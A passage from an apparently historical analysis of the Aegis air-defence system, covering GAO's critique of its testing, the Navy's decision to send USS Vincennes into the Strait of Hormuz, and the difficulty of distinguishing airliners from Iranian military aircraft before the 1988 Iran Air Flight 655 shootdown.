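GAO's most striking finding was how much the crews could work out beforehand. Before each jamming event, aircraft dropped chaff and then left the area for safety, which showed the crew when the drones would come and from which sector. The testers made the crew keep the SPY-1 off during these preparations only in 1983. Crews also received intelligence notices, and GAO found no test in which the intelligence was missing or wrong. Another set of notices had some details blacked out but gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and named the kind of aircraft that would launch the drones,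 from which a crew could deduce the type of drone and how it would fly. Range safety rules fixed the ship's position so that drones could arrive only from one predictable sector. The Navy's testers told GAO that it took no "mental magician" to know the direction. In April 1984 they also told Ticonderoga's captain the sector and geometry of the attack just before each test.

The weather also helped. Radar waves travel nearly in straight lines, so a low-flying target normally stays below the horizon until it is close. If the radar and the target are both 50 feet above the water, the target comes over the horizon at about 17 nautical miles. Sometimes layers in the air trap the waves and bend them along the surface, an effect called ducting, which lets the radar detect targets much farther away. Ducting helped Ticonderoga track two low-altitude drones in April 1984. If the count of 10 hits out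 of 11 is right, as many as two of the hits may have depended on ducting, though GAO did not claim that the ship would otherwise have missed the drones.

The Navy's test report gave the range and altitude at which the radar had detected the target but mentioned nothing unusual about the atmosphere. DOT&E did not make the ducting clear to Smith either. In a letter to him on 19 March 1986, it maintained that the cruiser tests had been as realistic as safety and equipment allowed. GAO reviewed the letter and DOT&E's reports to Congress and found "numerous incomplete or inaccurate statements" about how adequate the testing had been. It listed the limitations that DOT&E had failed to spell out, but deleted most of the list from the public version.

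The findings on Moorestown had the largest consequences for spending. The Pentagon reasoned that simulated engagements there with the first cruisers' radar had correctly predicted the results at sea, so it could trust later simulations for the destroyers. DOT&E told Congress that the correlation was "excellent". GAO did its own comparison, because the Navy had never added up its results at sea, and found that the simulations had not predicted the results for the most important step, hitting the target.

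As early as 1983, the head of DOT&E's predecessor office, a Navy admiral, rejected a draft test plan for the destroyer and called Moorestown insufficiently realistic. He wanted live missiles fired at realistic targets before any major production decision, but GAO could not find that requirement in any later plan. The site was also hardly neutral, since it stood on RCA's property and the programme office also used it to train crews and to show senior officers and members of Congress what Aegis could do.

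GAO concluded that the evidence did not support the high level of effectiveness that DOT&E had presented. It did not conclude that Aegis was ineffective, and it agreed with the Navy that the ships' ordinary crews had operated the system and that the measures were quantitative and reliable. In four of the other five programmes, GAO found that the operators were not typical, mostly because they were unusually skilled or experienced "golden crews", but it did not make this criticism of Ticonderoga.

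### The testers' replies

The Navy's testers had answers to most of these criticisms. They said they could not avoid giving away the direction of attack because test ranges had fixed boundaries and safety rules, and nobody could properly instrument a test in the open sea. GAO replied that a system for controlling drones far out at sea already existed, and that missiles with live warheads would need much less instrumentation because the destruction of a drone would show that the intercept had worked. The safety concern was real, though. Years later, DOT&E reported that a target drone had struck another Aegis cruiser, USS Chancellorsville, during a developmental test.

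Targets and missiles were scarce too, which the testers gave as the reason the destroyer's plan set no numerical standard for air defence and asked only for a "qualitative assessment". Scarcity is a good reason for a small sample, but, as GAO pointed out, it does not explain why nobody specified what level of performance would be good enough. Without such a figure, neither 10 out of 11 nor six out of 18 could officially count as a pass or a failure.

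Officials said that ships commonly got outside help with repairs in port. GAO accepted this but noted that a ship in combat may not be able to leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reported that the SPY-1 radar on Vincennes had worked below standard for at least 16 days before a repair on 6 June 1988. Her own sailors fixed it, but they needed a special part flown out to the Gulf of Oman. This suggests that a test in which the ship goes into port for help will overstate how often the radar is fully ready. The Pentagon called the fault "minor degradation". It does not explain the shootdown, which came 27 days after the repair, when the radar tracked the Airbus correctly according to the ship's tapes.

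On the warnings, the testers replied that it made no difference what the crew knew, because Aegis could run automatically without them. GAO's answer is among the deleted passages. The testers' argument holds for a test of whether the machine can detect and hit a drone by itself, since a computer gains nothing from a hint about the weather gauge or the launch aircraft. But the Pentagon's own directive defined operational effectiveness as what a system achieves "when used by representative personnel", so a test in which the crew did not matter would not measure it.

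The reply is also hard to reconcile with the explanation for the earlier result. If Ticonderoga hit only six of 18 drones because of poor training, the people aboard mattered a great deal.

This part of the dispute is the most relevant to Flight 655. The crew of Vincennes had to make sense of an unexpected aircraft with incomplete information during a gun battle. The men in the drone tests knew roughly when the target would come, where from and what it was. However many drones they hit, the Navy learned little about how a surprised crew would judge an ambiguous contact.

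### Hitting a target and recognising one

Both missiles that Rogers fired on 3 July 1988 hit the Airbus. Smith and his allies had spent five years arguing that Aegis might miss, and GAO's sharpest criticisms were reasons to think that it would miss more often in war than in tests. If they had been entirely right, the Navy would have had a worse defence against Soviet missiles, but not one more likely to misidentify an airliner as a fighter.

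GAO examined whether the physical environment of each test resembled the intended one. It found significant problems with five of the six weapons, mostly because the services had not tested them in European terrain and weather. For Aegis, the sixth, it found "no significant problems or limitations". GAO was comparing the tests with the environments named in the Pentagon's requirements, so this result means that the Navy tested Aegis in the setting it had specified. GAO had not been asked whether that setting resembled the Strait of Hormuz.

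The requirements had the same focus as the design documents. The destroyer's test plans called for action against air, surface and underwater threats, with and without help from friendly aircraft. GAO wrote that action against air threats included search, detection, tracking and engagement, but it did not list identification. Its questionnaire asked separately whether the targets in a test resembled real targets and whether the threats resembled real threats. For Aegis, GAO answered both questions together, explaining that "the targets are the threats". This was true on the test range, where only drones flew at the ship. GAO had based its questions on Pentagon directives and earlier studies, and none of the 11 questions on realism dealt with aircraft that the crew should not attack.

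The released text on Aegis therefore records no test of whether a crew could tell neutral aircraft from attackers. This is not strong evidence that no such test took place, because GAO deleted all its findings on how closely the targets resembled real ones and most of its findings on how hard the tests had pushed the equipment. Those passages could describe a trial with civilian traffic. Still, if the Navy had run one, officials defending the system after the shootdown would have had good reason to mention it.

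Testing identification takes a ship near an air route, a few military aircraft mixed in with the airliners, and a crew that does not know which is which. It does not require a missile or a drone, so the usual excuses would not have applied to such a trial. The testers could have counted both the attackers that the crew let through and the airliners that it marked as hostile. Drone tests could count only missed attackers, because no airliners were involved.

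Ticonderoga's deployment off Beirut was the nearest thing to a coastal trial, and accounts of it differ. The Naval Institute's magazine, Proceedings, praised her performance there. It later printed a letter from an officer who thought people had exaggerated how well her radar could follow contacts against the Lebanese coast. He wrote that she never detected a light plane that approached her near Beirut's harbour. Hone and colleagues treat the matter as unresolved. Even if the officer was right, he was describing a failure to detect an aircraft, whereas Vincennes had the airliner on radar from just after take-off.

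After the shootdown, Smith's criticism also covered identification. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* quoted him, as a frequent critic of Aegis, on the difficulty of identifying aircraft with certainty despite advances in technology. This was a fair point, but separate from his complaint about the drone tests.

Chelimsky (1988), the GAO director responsible for the study, described a more general version of the problem in *Weapons Testing*, her testimony to a House panel that September. Some test plans ignored the limits of other equipment that a weapon had to work with, so in some tests the weapon succeeded but its mission failed. She kept the testimony unclassified by not naming the weapons, so this may not refer to Aegis.

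### Navy testing now

GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (January 2026) reports that several of the old limits remain. New ships are often busy with deployments, training or repairs when testers want them. The Navy has not developed the target needed for at least one planned test. Safety rules prevent the most realistic tests of a ship's last defences while people are on board.

For close-range tests, the Navy uses the former destroyer Paul F. Foster, which is remotely controlled and can face incoming missiles with nobody aboard. This answers part of the old argument about safety, but the ship is nearly 50 years old and in poor condition. It has not been in dry dock since 2012. Workers have patched the hull with composites because welding could damage it further, and low-pressure water blew a hole in one tank during cleaning. The Navy has not decided how to replace the ship. It had identified five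 destroyers as possible successors, but in October 2024 the Navy Secretary extended their service lives.

Simulation has become more important than it was at Moorestown, and the Navy now checks its models against live firings. The old test ship's firings supply much of the data for this, which makes the ship more useful. Officials from DOT&E and the Navy's test force told GAO they would still need such a ship in the 2030s. Acquisition officials replied they had no formal requirement for one after fiscal 2029.

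GAO's most relevant criticism concerns who plans the tests. Navy test officials told the auditors that they had traditionally checked ships against a list of specifications written years earlier, so a ship could pass without anyone asking whether it met the fleet's needs. Since 2021 the Navy has been trying to organise tests around missions instead. But officers from the commands that crew and train the ships said they had little part in the planning and could not make sure that the tests reflected current threats. GAO recommended that the Navy give them a consistent place on the planning teams. The Navy did not agree, though it accepted a recommendation on digital test tools and part of one on replacing the test ship.

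Aegis is still being tested. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 entry, *Aegis Modernization Program*, describes a March 2025 trial aboard USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as Vincennes. Tracking exercises revealed performance problems in Aegis and in the network that lets ships share radar data, and mechanical and electrical faults in the ship cut the trial short. Tests of this generation of the system continued to show unreliable hardware and unstable software in the SPY-1 radar and the displays. DOT&E judged one recent version unsuitable for operations because it was not reliable or available enough.

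The newest version went to sea in a destroyer that the Navy accepted in June 2023. The Navy expects to finish operational tests of this version in fiscal 2028, and until then DOT&E has too little data to determine whether it is effective. DOT&E's public entry covers tracking, reliability and cyber security, but does not mention any test of distinguishing neutral aircraft from hostile ones. The detailed findings on effectiveness are secret, as they were in 1988.

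## The decision to send USS Vincennes to the Strait of Hormuz

On 20 April 1988 the Navy pulled Vincennes out of a fleet exercise and ordered the cruiser to the Persian Gulf. No Aegis ship had operated inside the Gulf before. The order came six days after a mine damaged the frigate Samuel B. Roberts and two days after American forces retaliated by attacking Iranian oil platforms and warships.

### The case for an Aegis cruiser

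The Navy had been escorting tankers through the strait without Aegis since the previous summer. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Escorts 2 Tankers Into Persian Gulf* describes the first convoy, in July 1987. The cruiser Fox led two Kuwaiti tankers through, while the destroyer Kidd and the frigate Crommelin sailed between them and the Iranian shore. Iran had prepared sites on that shore for the Silkworm, a Chinese missile that can hit ships from land.

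According to the Fogarty report, Iran fired ten Silkworm missiles at Kuwait and damaged two tankers, one of them the American-flagged Sea Isle City. Iran also built seven more launch sites around the Strait of Hormuz.

Admiral Crowe based his defence of the deployment on the threat from Iran's Silkworm missiles. In his review of the inquiry, he wrote that other attackers had to enter international waters or airspace, where countermeasures were more likely to work. Iran could launch a Silkworm from its own territory at a few minutes' notice, and the missile would arrive within seconds carrying a very large explosive charge. No American ship was better able to stop one than an Aegis cruiser, so Crowe "strongly" endorsed keeping one in the region for as long as the Silkworm remained a likely threat.

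"Seconds" is a slight exaggeration. The Silkworm flies somewhat slower than sound, covering about nine nautical miles a minute, so a ship 18 miles from the launcher would have about two minutes. That is still less than the three minutes Phillips allowed for a supersonic missile fired from 100 miles away. The Navy had built Aegis to react that quickly, so in this respect the ship suited the Gulf well.

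Crowe signed his review on 18 August 1988, four months after the deployment order and six weeks after the shootdown. It is good evidence of how he justified the decision, but weaker evidence of why it was made in April. The Silkworm sites had been there for months, but by 20 April the United States and Iran had also fought a battle. *Operation Praying Mantis*, an online history named after the American retaliation, reports that Navy divers had recovered mines near Samuel B. Roberts whose serial numbers matched those on a captured Iranian minelayer. Aegis could not counter mines, so the likeliest reading is that the mining and the battle led Washington to send more ships, and that the Silkworm explains why one of them was an Aegis cruiser.

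Not everyone ranked the threats as Crowe did. Under a standing order for American ships in the Gulf, amended in September 1986, the most serious threat was a terrorist or suicide attack, most likely by a boat or aircraft that seemed to behave normally until the last moment. Fogarty still listed this order among those that applied in 1988. A captain mainly needs speed to stop a Silkworm, but he has to recognise a disguised suicide aircraft before he can stop it, and Aegis did not provide a way to do that.

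### Stark and the Navy chief's objection

Captains had learned from the attack on USS Stark what could happen if they waited. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage jet carrying two Exocet missiles was hunting for targets northeast of Bahrain. Its pilot saw Stark on his radar and assumed it was a tanker, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's account of the Navy's year. The frigate first detected the jet nine minutes before the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission*. An Exocet hit the ship two minutes after the launch, and 37 sailors died. A board of inquiry found the captain's failure to defend the ship unacceptable, and his naval career ended.

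There is little evidence that the attack on Stark influenced the choice of an Aegis ship. Crowe cited the attack to explain why the United States had revised its rules of engagement, but left it out of his argument for the deployment. The evidence that it affected captains who later served in the Gulf is much clearer. Fogarty included it among the main reasons Rogers decided to fire. While the inquiry was still under way, a senior defence official told the Los Angeles Times that if the Navy punished anyone, "you come down on them for the Stark, not for this".

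Cox writes that the Defense Secretary approved the orders to send an Aegis cruiser over the objection of Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Chief of Naval Operations. Cox directed the Navy's history office, so the claim deserves some weight, but he makes it in half a sentence and gives neither a reason for the objection nor a specific source. His general sources are the Fogarty report and *The Twilight War* (2012), a history of the conflict with Iran by the Joint Chiefs' historian David Crist. The claim probably comes from Crist's book because, as Crowe noted, Fogarty's inquiry did not focus on the decision to use an Aegis cruiser.

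Even if Trost did object, he could as easily have been worried about the short notice, or about risking a billion-dollar ship in narrow waters, as about airliners.

### Six weeks to get ready

The Navy first wanted Vincennes to leave on 21 April, one day after the order. The ship left on 25 April, crossed the Pacific to Subic Bay in the Philippines and began its first Gulf patrol on 1 June. Because of the rush, it missed two exercises designed for ships joining the Gulf force, one at Point Mugu in California and one at Barking Sands in Hawaii. It had completed some training for the Gulf before the order and did more on the way.

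| Date in 1988 | Training | Gulf-related content |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 February | Gulf exercise within a larger fleet exercise | Simulated tanker escort; Silkworms; terrorist aircraft and boats |
| 8–19 April | Second fleet exercise, which she left early | Silkworms; fast patrol boats; rules of engagement |
| 6–20 May | Three exercises on rules of engagement | Interpreting the Gulf rules and responding correctly |
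| 9–12 May | Training off Subic Bay | Two successful missile firings; an attack by 17 aircraft; Silkworms; fast boats by day and night |
| 11 May | Briefing at Subic Bay | Lessons from using the SPY-1 radar near the strait |
| 21–24 May | Training with the carrier group in the Gulf of Oman | Air attacks; Silkworms; working with aircraft |

Fogarty judged this training adequate, and Rogers and two of his senior officers testified that the ship was well prepared. The escorts that fought in the April battle had more time, having begun training together off southern California ten months earlier (U.S. Naval Institute, 1989). They started with the rules of engagement, small fast boats and slow, low-flying aircraft, and later added Silkworm missiles and the boarding of merchant ships. Vincennes covered most of the same subjects in much less time.

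The exercise most relevant to Flight 655 took place on 9 May. Ten Air Force and seven Marine Corps aircraft attacked the cruiser in airspace that also contained aircraft from a separate missile exercise and the normal traffic around Clark, an American air base. The next day, the participants reconstructed the events from what the ship's large screens had shown and found that the crew had had to distinguish the attackers from many other aircraft. This task was similar, at least in theory, to the one in the Gulf.

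In the exercise, the crew identified aircraft mainly with Mode 4, the encrypted military IFF. This works well when most of the non-hostile aircraft nearby are American and carry the right key. Off Bandar Abbas, it could not distinguish an Iranian fighter from an airliner, because neither would reply. The inquiry's summary does not cover how the crew dealt with any civilian aircraft around Clark. A crew could do well in this exercise without learning anything that would help them recognise an airliner.

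Rogers also reorganised his combat information centre on the way to the Philippines. Vincennes was to coordinate air defence for the whole Gulf force, so he gave that job to an experienced officer at a console close to his own. That officer also advised him on threats to the ship and spoke to headquarters by radio. This took responsibility from the ship's own air-warfare coordinator, whom Fogarty described as "acting largely as a console operator". General Crist thought the change sensible in itself, but noted that an inexperienced officer had taken over as coordinator, which removed a second check on reports about aircraft. Fogarty added that the extra radio work made it harder for the experienced officer to assess the airliner himself.

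Rogers had introduced the new arrangement to suit the Gulf, and the crew had practised it off Subic Bay and again with the carrier. On 3 July it left him relying heavily on one busy man.

### Boats below and no fighters above

The cruiser entered the Gulf in late May. On its way through the strait, it passed a tanker still burning 20 hours after Iranian speedboats attacked it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). The speedboats soon took up more of the crew's attention than the Silkworm missiles did.

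Part of the reason was a change of policy on 29 April, four days after Vincennes sailed, when the United States extended its protection from American-flagged ships to all neutral shipping. Kelley's *Better Lucky Than Good*, a naval officer's thesis on the escort operation, argues that this decision laid the groundwork for the shootdown. American captains now had a reason to intervene whenever Iranian boats threatened a neutral merchant ship. In June Vincennes spent 13 days patrolling near the strait and nine on escort duty in the central Gulf.

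Vincennes first ran into trouble on 2 June, the second day of her first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, which international law allowed. Two American officers recalled in a later U.S. Naval Institute case study of the shootdown that Vincennes was too close to the frigate. Rogers took control of USS Sides and told her captain, Robert Hattan, to move in behind the Iranian ship. Hattan protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters agreed with him, released Sides and ordered Vincennes to back off. In his own book, Rogers presented himself as the cautious one and gave the wrong date for the incident, an error he later conceded.

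This history makes it hard to blame the deployment alone for the gun battle on 3 July. Cox writes that Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role than air defence, and that he left his assigned station that morning and headed towards the strait until the commander of his destroyer squadron overruled him. In Fogarty's account, which is more favourable to Rogers, the same commander ordered him north to investigate the boats. In both accounts, Vincennes was fighting boats when the airliner took off, although Crowe's argument for sending her had little to do with boats. Captain David Carlson, who had taken command of Sides from Hattan, asked in the case study, "Why do you want an Aegis cruiser out there shooting up boats?"

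Vincennes also had no combat air patrol, meaning fighters already in the air nearby. Fogarty wrote that without one, the crew could not identify Flight 655 by sight. The carrier USS Forrestal, outside the Persian Gulf in the northern Gulf of Oman, launched an F-14 and an E-2C radar aircraft at about the time Flight 655 took off. The E-2C joined the ships' data link two minutes later, but its own sensors never detected the airliner.

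Carriers usually stayed well away from the strait. In April the group around USS Enterprise had been about 200 nautical miles from it, according to another U.S. Naval Institute article. A fighter flying at 600 knots needs 20 minutes to cover that distance, and Flight 655 was in the air for only seven minutes. A pilot could have inspected the Airbus only if he had already been patrolling nearby. In the open ocean, the carrier group's fighters would normally have flown such patrols.

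### The argument over the choice

Several critics thought the ship was in the wrong place. James Woolsey, a former undersecretary of the Navy, told the Los Angeles Times that ships like Vincennes were designed for "blue water", with few noncombatants nearby to confuse "men and computers". He called the Gulf mission "the naval equivalent of a street fight". In a separate article on identification, the newspaper wrote that Aegis was designed to operate within a large carrier group and was never meant to work alone in a closed sea.

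Engineers had, however, listed convoy escort among the ship's possible missions, and on 3 July Vincennes was exchanging data with USS Sides and could call on a carrier. It was alone mainly in the sense that nobody could go and look at an aircraft for it.

Retired Rear Admiral Eugene Carroll went further than Woolsey. He said that putting such a ship in a "lake" made most of her special qualities irrelevant, and that her technology may have led commanders to think it foolproof. His first claim is too strong, because a ship near a hostile coast needs to react quickly to missiles, and Aegis could. His second claim has better support. Carlson had judged the aircraft harmless, but when he heard that Rogers intended to shoot it down, he began to doubt himself and assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he did not. He therefore kept his assessment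 to himself. Fogarty found that Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the Gulf force and agreed to the shooting, had also relied partly on his confidence in Aegis. Commanders might have questioned the same crew more if it had been aboard an older cruiser.

Carlson also suspected that the ship's reputation affected her crew. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he said his guess was that they felt a need to prove Aegis in the Gulf. That does not explain why she was ordered there.

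Crowe himself had complained that the Navy was "fighting in a lake", but he argued that the Silkworm justified the risk. The critics quoted in the press that July did not really dispute this. They could have argued that other ships were good enough. In the 1991 Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, which did not have Aegis, shot down an Iraqi Silkworm with two missiles, as a sailor from the battleship Missouri recalled to the Navy Memorial (2014). This single success, which came after the 1988 debate, shows that Aegis was not the only possible defence, but not that an older system was as dependable.

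In August the Navy postponed the departure of another Aegis cruiser, USS Mobile Bay, which was due to join the Gulf force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Won't Replace Vincennes in Gulf With Another of Its Aegis Cruisers*, officers would not discuss the reason on the record, but military sources linked the delay to the coming ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. That reason fits Crowe's condition that the ship should stay while the Silkworm was a likely threat, so the delay is poor evidence that the Navy had accepted the critics' case.

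Crowe and Woolsey could both be right, because they were discussing different kinds of radar contact. A Silkworm comes off the coast low and at more than 500 knots, and few harmless things look like that on radar, so the captain's main problem is to hit it in time. An airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas gives the captain more time, but he has to work out what it is. Aegis was well suited to stopping the missile but offered little extra help in identifying the airliner. Crowe's argument therefore justifies having the cruiser near the strait, but it does not answer the objection about identification.

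Sending a different ship would not have solved the problem of identifying aircraft. An older cruiser would have had the same IFF, the same lack of fighters and the same orders to presume that aircraft from Iran were hostile. Its radar would probably have given the captain less warning. Retired Rear Admiral James Winnefeld, a former task force commander, came closest to this view in the July debate. He saw the real dilemma as "commerce as usual" in the middle of a small war, more than the cramped geography or the short decision time.

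If the Navy needed Aegis against the Silkworm, it also needed to prepare the crew for civilian traffic. Congressman Denny Smith proposed sending fighter pilots to identify aircraft by sight, which he considered the only certain method. The Pentagon had required visual identification in Vietnam after American forces shot down at least one of their own jets. In the Gulf this would have meant keeping fighters close to the strait for long periods. Fogarty suggested a cheaper measure, in which some of the drones in live missile exercises would fly like airliners, with civil transponder codes, close to others playing the enemy. Alternatively, the aircraft that played attackers in exercises could pose as airliners. The Navy could have added a few such flights to the exercise on 9 May, which already had 17 aircraft attacking the ship.

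## Sorting airliners from attackers over the Gulf

At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in the week ending 13 July 1988, about one every six minutes. The count, from the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry under Fogarty, covers a period after the loss of Flight 655, so traffic in June may have been heavier if some airlines had since stayed away. Twelve of the Gulf's 18 commercial routes crossed its southern part and the Strait of Hormuz, where Vincennes spent much of June.

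Most of this traffic gave crews little trouble. An airliner was relatively easy to identify if it flew high, stayed away from Iran and came from a country outside the war. Flights out of Bandar Abbas were harder to identify because they took off in Iran, from the only airfield in the southern Gulf that Iranian military and civil aircraft shared. The short flights also stayed low. Controllers had assigned Flight 655 an altitude of 14,000 feet.

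### Clues that pointed both ways

The Fogarty report lists the habits of both kinds of aircraft, and they overlap on almost every point that a ship could measure.

| Clue | Airliner | Iranian military aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Airbus: 350–370 knots climbing, 450–460 cruising | F-14: 250 knots climbing to its patrol station, 350–400 on patrol, 500–550 when intercepting |
| Route | Usually near the centre of an airway | Sometimes along the same airways |
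| Transponder | Civil codes, which some airliners changed while crossing the Gulf | Military codes, civil codes or no reply |
| Voice radio | Can answer on the civil distress frequency if the pilots are listening | Some answer; an Iranian patrol aircraft did on 3 July |
| Reaction to a fire-control radar | None, because airliners normally have no warning receiver | May notice it and turn away |

Speed alone did not distinguish Flight 655 from an F-14, because the airliner was doing about 380 knots when the missiles hit it, which is normal for an F-14 on patrol. But the airliner was also climbing. An F-14 climbing to a patrol station usually flew at about 250 knots, so an aircraft flying at well over 300 knots as it climbed looked more like an Airbus. This would not have ruled out a fighter in a hurry, but it would have helped a crew that could see speed and climb together. The large screens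 on Vincennes did not allow that.

An aircraft's position was a weaker clue to its identity than it seemed. The briefing for ships joining the Gulf force described the civil traffic as "very complex but ordered" and told crews to worry about aircraft that departed from the normal pattern. Flight 655 was well inside its airway, Amber 59, which was 20 nautical miles wide near Bandar Abbas, but a screen on Vincennes showed the airway as a single line. The airliner was about 3.4 miles west of the centreline, and Rogers took this as evidence that it was not an airliner because those he had watched kept to the middle.

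Crowe called the point peripheral, since an attacker would probably fly in an airway if that confused his target. Iraqi pilots had already followed the air routes out to attack ships and home again. Flying inside an airway therefore did little to clear an aircraft, although flying off the centreline made it more suspicious.

### One radio

A crew that could not identify an aircraft from its behaviour could try asking the pilot. American ships in the Gulf had one VHF radio for this, which they kept on 121.5 megahertz, the international distress frequency. Retuning it could take more than an hour, and a ship could not listen for distress calls while talking to civilian controllers in Dubai or Abu Dhabi, who were most likely to know which airliners were due.

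Ships also sent warnings on 243 megahertz, the military distress frequency, although the same briefing had told them that commercial aircraft would not answer there. Experts from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted seven challenges to Flight 655 on that frequency, which the airliner had no equipment to receive (UPI, 1988). Four more went out on 121.5 megahertz, which Iran Air had told its crews to monitor. Fogarty thought the pilots probably were not listening to it, because they were busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of Iranian controllers.

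Even a pilot who heard a warning might not have known it was for him. Fogarty found that the standard wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. A typical message on 3 July addressed an "unidentified aircraft" and gave its course, speed and altitude, which each pilot within range had to compare with his own instruments.

If the captain got no answer by radio, he was under standing orders to attract the aircraft's attention in other ways. These included locking on with a fire-control radar, manoeuvring to bring weapons to bear, using flares and signal lights, training the guns, and firing warning shots. A pilot miles away would notice little of this, and an airliner's crew could not detect the radar at all. An innocent aircraft would therefore carry on as before and seem to be ignoring repeated warnings.

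Timetables might have helped, but the task force did not send its ships airline departure times until 28 June, five days before the shootdown. That message listed Flight 655 for 9:50 a.m. local time on Tuesdays and Sundays. Crews' only information on airliners' transponder codes came from what other ships had noted and passed on. Fogarty concluded that the ships had too little current information, but added that with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, no single ship could easily have kept an accurate list.

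Vincennes received more information about threats. Between 18 June and 2 July, the task force sent the ship at least five warnings or updates about Iranian forces, several of them about fighters at Bandar Abbas.

### 150 challenges

The task force's staff later reviewed the 150 radio challenges its ships had issued between 2 June and 2 July 1988, about five a day. Of these, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Fogarty did not break down the other 23. The destroyer USS Spruance, patrolling the eastern entrance to the strait, issued the most.

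At the rate Oman's controllers recorded in July, nearly 8,000 commercial flights would have passed through their airspace in those 31 days. Two challenges is very few by comparison, which suggests that crews recognised almost all the airliners without speaking to them. The figures are less reassuring about Bandar Abbas, because most of the 8,000 flights were easy to identify. The staff may also have relied on the ships' own judgement of what they had challenged, though Fogarty did not say. If so, an airliner that a crew mistook for a fighter, and that flew past without answering, would be counted among the 125.

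The statistics also suggest that crews had got used to dealing with military aircraft. An aircraft challenged by a ship was about 60 times as likely to be Iranian military as to be an airliner. Ships challenged no Iranian F-14s before 18 June, then seven between that date and 2 July.

One of the few conflicts with an airliner nearly ended in a collision. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton issued almost continuous challenges to an aircraft landing at Dubai. The pilot of British Airways Flight 147 acknowledged, turned as the ship directed, and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested formally, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

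The British Airways crew listened, answered and obeyed, as the Navy wanted. But the frigate was directing them in an airport's approach area, and its one VHF radio was tuned to the distress frequency, so the ship's crew could not check with the controller who was separating traffic there. Navy officers saw a turn away as the obvious way for a pilot to prove he was harmless, but it could be the most dangerous thing for him to do.

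### The order and the doctrine statement

Two easily confused rules about enemy labels were in force on Vincennes on 3 July. One was a May order from the task group directing its ships' crews to identify all tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The other was a doctrine statement in the Aegis computers, which applied an enemy label automatically.

The doctrine statement, named HIFASTTHR, could not have affected an airliner. It applied to unidentified tracks at least 30 miles away, at 55,000 feet or higher, and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655 reached only 13,500 feet and about 380 knots. The conditions would suit the high-flying supersonic missiles the Navy expected from the Soviet Union. Iranian F-14s, the aircraft the crew feared, had flown at no more than about 550 knots when intercepting, so the statement would not have covered them either.

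Other statements made the computers query the transponders of all tracks beyond five miles once a minute and alert operators to aircraft coming towards the ship. The Fogarty report notes that no track set off an alert during the engagement. But the listed conditions include any inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles, so the list is probably incomplete. None of the statements in the released version was meant to pick out likely airliners.

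As Flight 655 left the coast, a radar operator selected its track and gave it its first label, "unknown assumed enemy", as the order required. The only other aircraft with that label at the time was an Iranian P-3 patrol plane about 60 miles to the west. When Vincennes challenged the P-3, its crew replied that they were on a search mission and would stay clear. An Iranian C-130 transport that took off just as the cruiser was firing got the same label, and none of the three aircraft attacked anyone.

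In his review of 5 August, General Crist wrote that he would have this guidance corrected, and he put the word "all" in quotation marks. He also mentioned the criteria for identifying an aircraft as commercial, but censors removed most of that sentence. The task force therefore had some way of classifying an aircraft as an airliner. But under the order, every aircraft departing Iran was presumed to be an enemy until someone found a reason to reclassify it.

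On paper, "assumed enemy" was a working label that did not by itself give a captain permission to fire. That permission depended on the rules of engagement, which came from Crist's own command and were stricter: "Positive identification of an aircraft is mandatory before declaring the aircraft hostile". The only exception was for an aircraft that committed a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

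Captains had to infer intent from behaviour, and an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas could easily behave much like an attacker by leaving a military airfield, heading for the ship at moderate height and ignoring the radio. Standing orders stated that the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack". Crowe defended Rogers, arguing that he had every right to connect the aircraft with the boats he was fighting until someone proved otherwise, and that no such proof came.

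An airliner on this route could hardly overcome the presumption that it was hostile, and it is hard to say what would have counted as proof that it wasn't. Neither Mode 4 nor visual identification by a fighter was possible. Fogarty wrote that captains could not disregard even a commercial aircraft in an airway, because it might be on a suicide mission. The remaining ways for an aircraft to appear harmless were to answer on the radio, turn away, or fly above 25,000 feet, where Fogarty thought captains would probably not see a threat. Flight 655 was not going to climb that high, and its pilots probably never heard the warnings.

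### No word for a neutral

The identity labels available to the ships made this worse. Vincennes and nearby ships shared tracks over a radio data link called Link 11, whose messages seem to have had no label for neutrals. The Navy's later system, Link 16, added "neutral" and renamed "unknown assumed enemy" as "suspect". This suggests the Navy came to find the old labels inadequate.

It is less certain whether the Aegis computers had a neutral label for use inside the ship. Fogarty's findings mention tracks marked friendly, "unknown pending", "unknown evaluated" and "assumed enemy", but none marked neutral. The text labels on the large screens had room for "COMAIR", the Navy's shorthand for a commercial flight, but adding it did not change the track's assigned identity.

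With a neutral label available, an operator who was unsure about Flight 655 could have entered something other than a type of enemy, and other ships could have seen his judgement on their screens. The label would not have identified the aircraft, because someone would still have had to decide that it applied.

### How likely was an F-14?

Before looking at any clue about a particular aircraft, a crew could have asked what usually took off from Bandar Abbas. This is the base rate. If a certain period normally brings *C* civil departures and *F* departures by F-14s, the chance that an unknown departure is an F-14 is

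*F* ÷ (*F* + *C*).

Finding *C* takes some care. The copy of the inquiry that the U.S. Department of Defense released in 1988 lists ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas on 3 July. Several have the same flight number and departure time. Flight 236, for example, appears three times at 12:40, for Bandar Lengeh, Shiraz and Tehran, and was presumably one aircraft making several stops. Counted this way there were six departures. (One entry reads 334 where the fuller release has 134, which looks like a misprint.)

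For *F*, the fuller release gives the times of the daily F-14 patrols from 25 June to 2 July. Three began at 8:30 local time, three at 10:30 and two at 16:30. Flight 655 was scheduled for 9:50 and left at 10:17.

In the table, each patrol counts as one departure, and its listed start counts as the take-off time. The one-hour window runs from 9:47 to 10:47, half an hour either side of the airliner's actual take-off.

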